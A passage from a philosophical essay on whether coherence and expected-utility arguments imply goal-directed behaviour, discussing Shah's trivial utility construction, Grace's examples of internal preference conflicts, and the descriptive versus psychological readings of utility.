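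Her method may still be sensible if it usually saves a lot of effort, but that is a claim about its results and could be false. The students who chose among sums of money set higher standards for longer lists. No single value for the effort of checking a sum could justify this. If we added a taste for long searches to their utilities, we could still claim that they were maximising, but then it is hard to see what behaviour would count against that claim.

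### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how far this kind of redescription can go. Take any agent, and write down what it would do after every possible history of the world. Now define a utility function over histories that gives 1 for each step at which the agent does that and 0 for each step at which it does anything else:

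U(history, action) = 1 if the agent would take that action after that history, and 0 otherwise

The agent maximises this function perfectly, as does a robot that only twitches or one that always picks the action whose name comes first in the alphabet. Shah was responding to the idea that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals because it will look like an expected-utility maximiser. If everything looks like an expected-utility maximiser, looking like one doesn't show that an AI must pursue goals.

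The same construction removes the contrast between ideal and limited agents. Players who kept walking to the farther restaurant count as maximising a utility function that rewards that walk. But this does little to help a critic show that limited agents are really ideal, because it would also make the twitching robot ideal.

One way to restrict the description is to let utility depend only on what the world is like at a given time, not on how it got there. Shah notes that this makes the theorems of expected utility more informative but leaves out things people care about. For instance, someone may want to have kept a promise, which depends on the past.

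In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) looks inside the agent instead. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple are enjoying a chat. The second couple want an outing, but they stay put because one insists on the mountains and the other on the sea. The two cars behave identically for now, but only the second couple have a conflict to resolve, and they will probably drive off once they resolve it.

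In another of her examples, a software assistant signs its user up for a $5 gym membership. It upgrades to a $7 one that adds morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the first. If the assistant wants the user to have money and a good membership, but weighs these inconsistently from one deal to the next, it has a reason to change. It has no such reason if it wanted exactly this sequence of deals. Grace thinks that such pressures make goal-directed behaviour more likely, though she doesn't claim to know how strong they are. Her reply restores a difference between agents that maximise and agents that only look as if they do, provided we can identify something inside them as preferences.

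A similar check can distinguish an adopted goal from a taste for finishing things. Suppose coffee is worth 1.0 and posting the letter 0.9. An agent with the adopted goal and an agent with the taste behave alike until somebody tells them these values, without their having to work them out. If an agent was keeping to the letter only to avoid thinking, it should now go for coffee. If finishing what it started is worth an extra 0.2 to it, the letter is worth 1.1 and it should still post the letter.

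### What "utility" has to mean

In these arguments, "utility" may mean a number that summarises an agent's choices or something that the agent estimates and compares when it decides. Mongin stresses that a utility function may represent someone's preferences even if she doesn't maximise it. In a later article, Mongin (2018) also rejects as too simple the view that decision theory only puts everyday talk of beliefs and desires into formal language.

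The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, like Shah's construction, need only the descriptive reading. The argument that ideal agents never take up goals doesn't require them to calculate utilities either, but it does require that we attach utility only to things like the letter's arrival. If we could also attach utility to the marker being on, the marker would change what the agent does, and the proof would fail.

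Russell and Wefald's procedure requires the psychological reading of utility, because the agent has to compare estimated utilities while it is running. Bounded optimality requires neither that reading nor those comparisons, because Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as an external measure of how well the agent's design works, which the agent itself need not represent.

The test for goal adoption holds an agent's utilities constant, so what the agent values has to be a fact about it that is independent of what it does on this occasion. Its choices in other situations can be evidence of what it values, and so can what it does when somebody else has done the thinking. The agent doesn't have to represent its values as numbers, and people seldom do, but it must value outcomes in some way before it can adopt one as a goal. The post-sorting machine that always uses the middle method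 doesn't value outcomes, even though its designer values accurate sorting and chose the best program for it.
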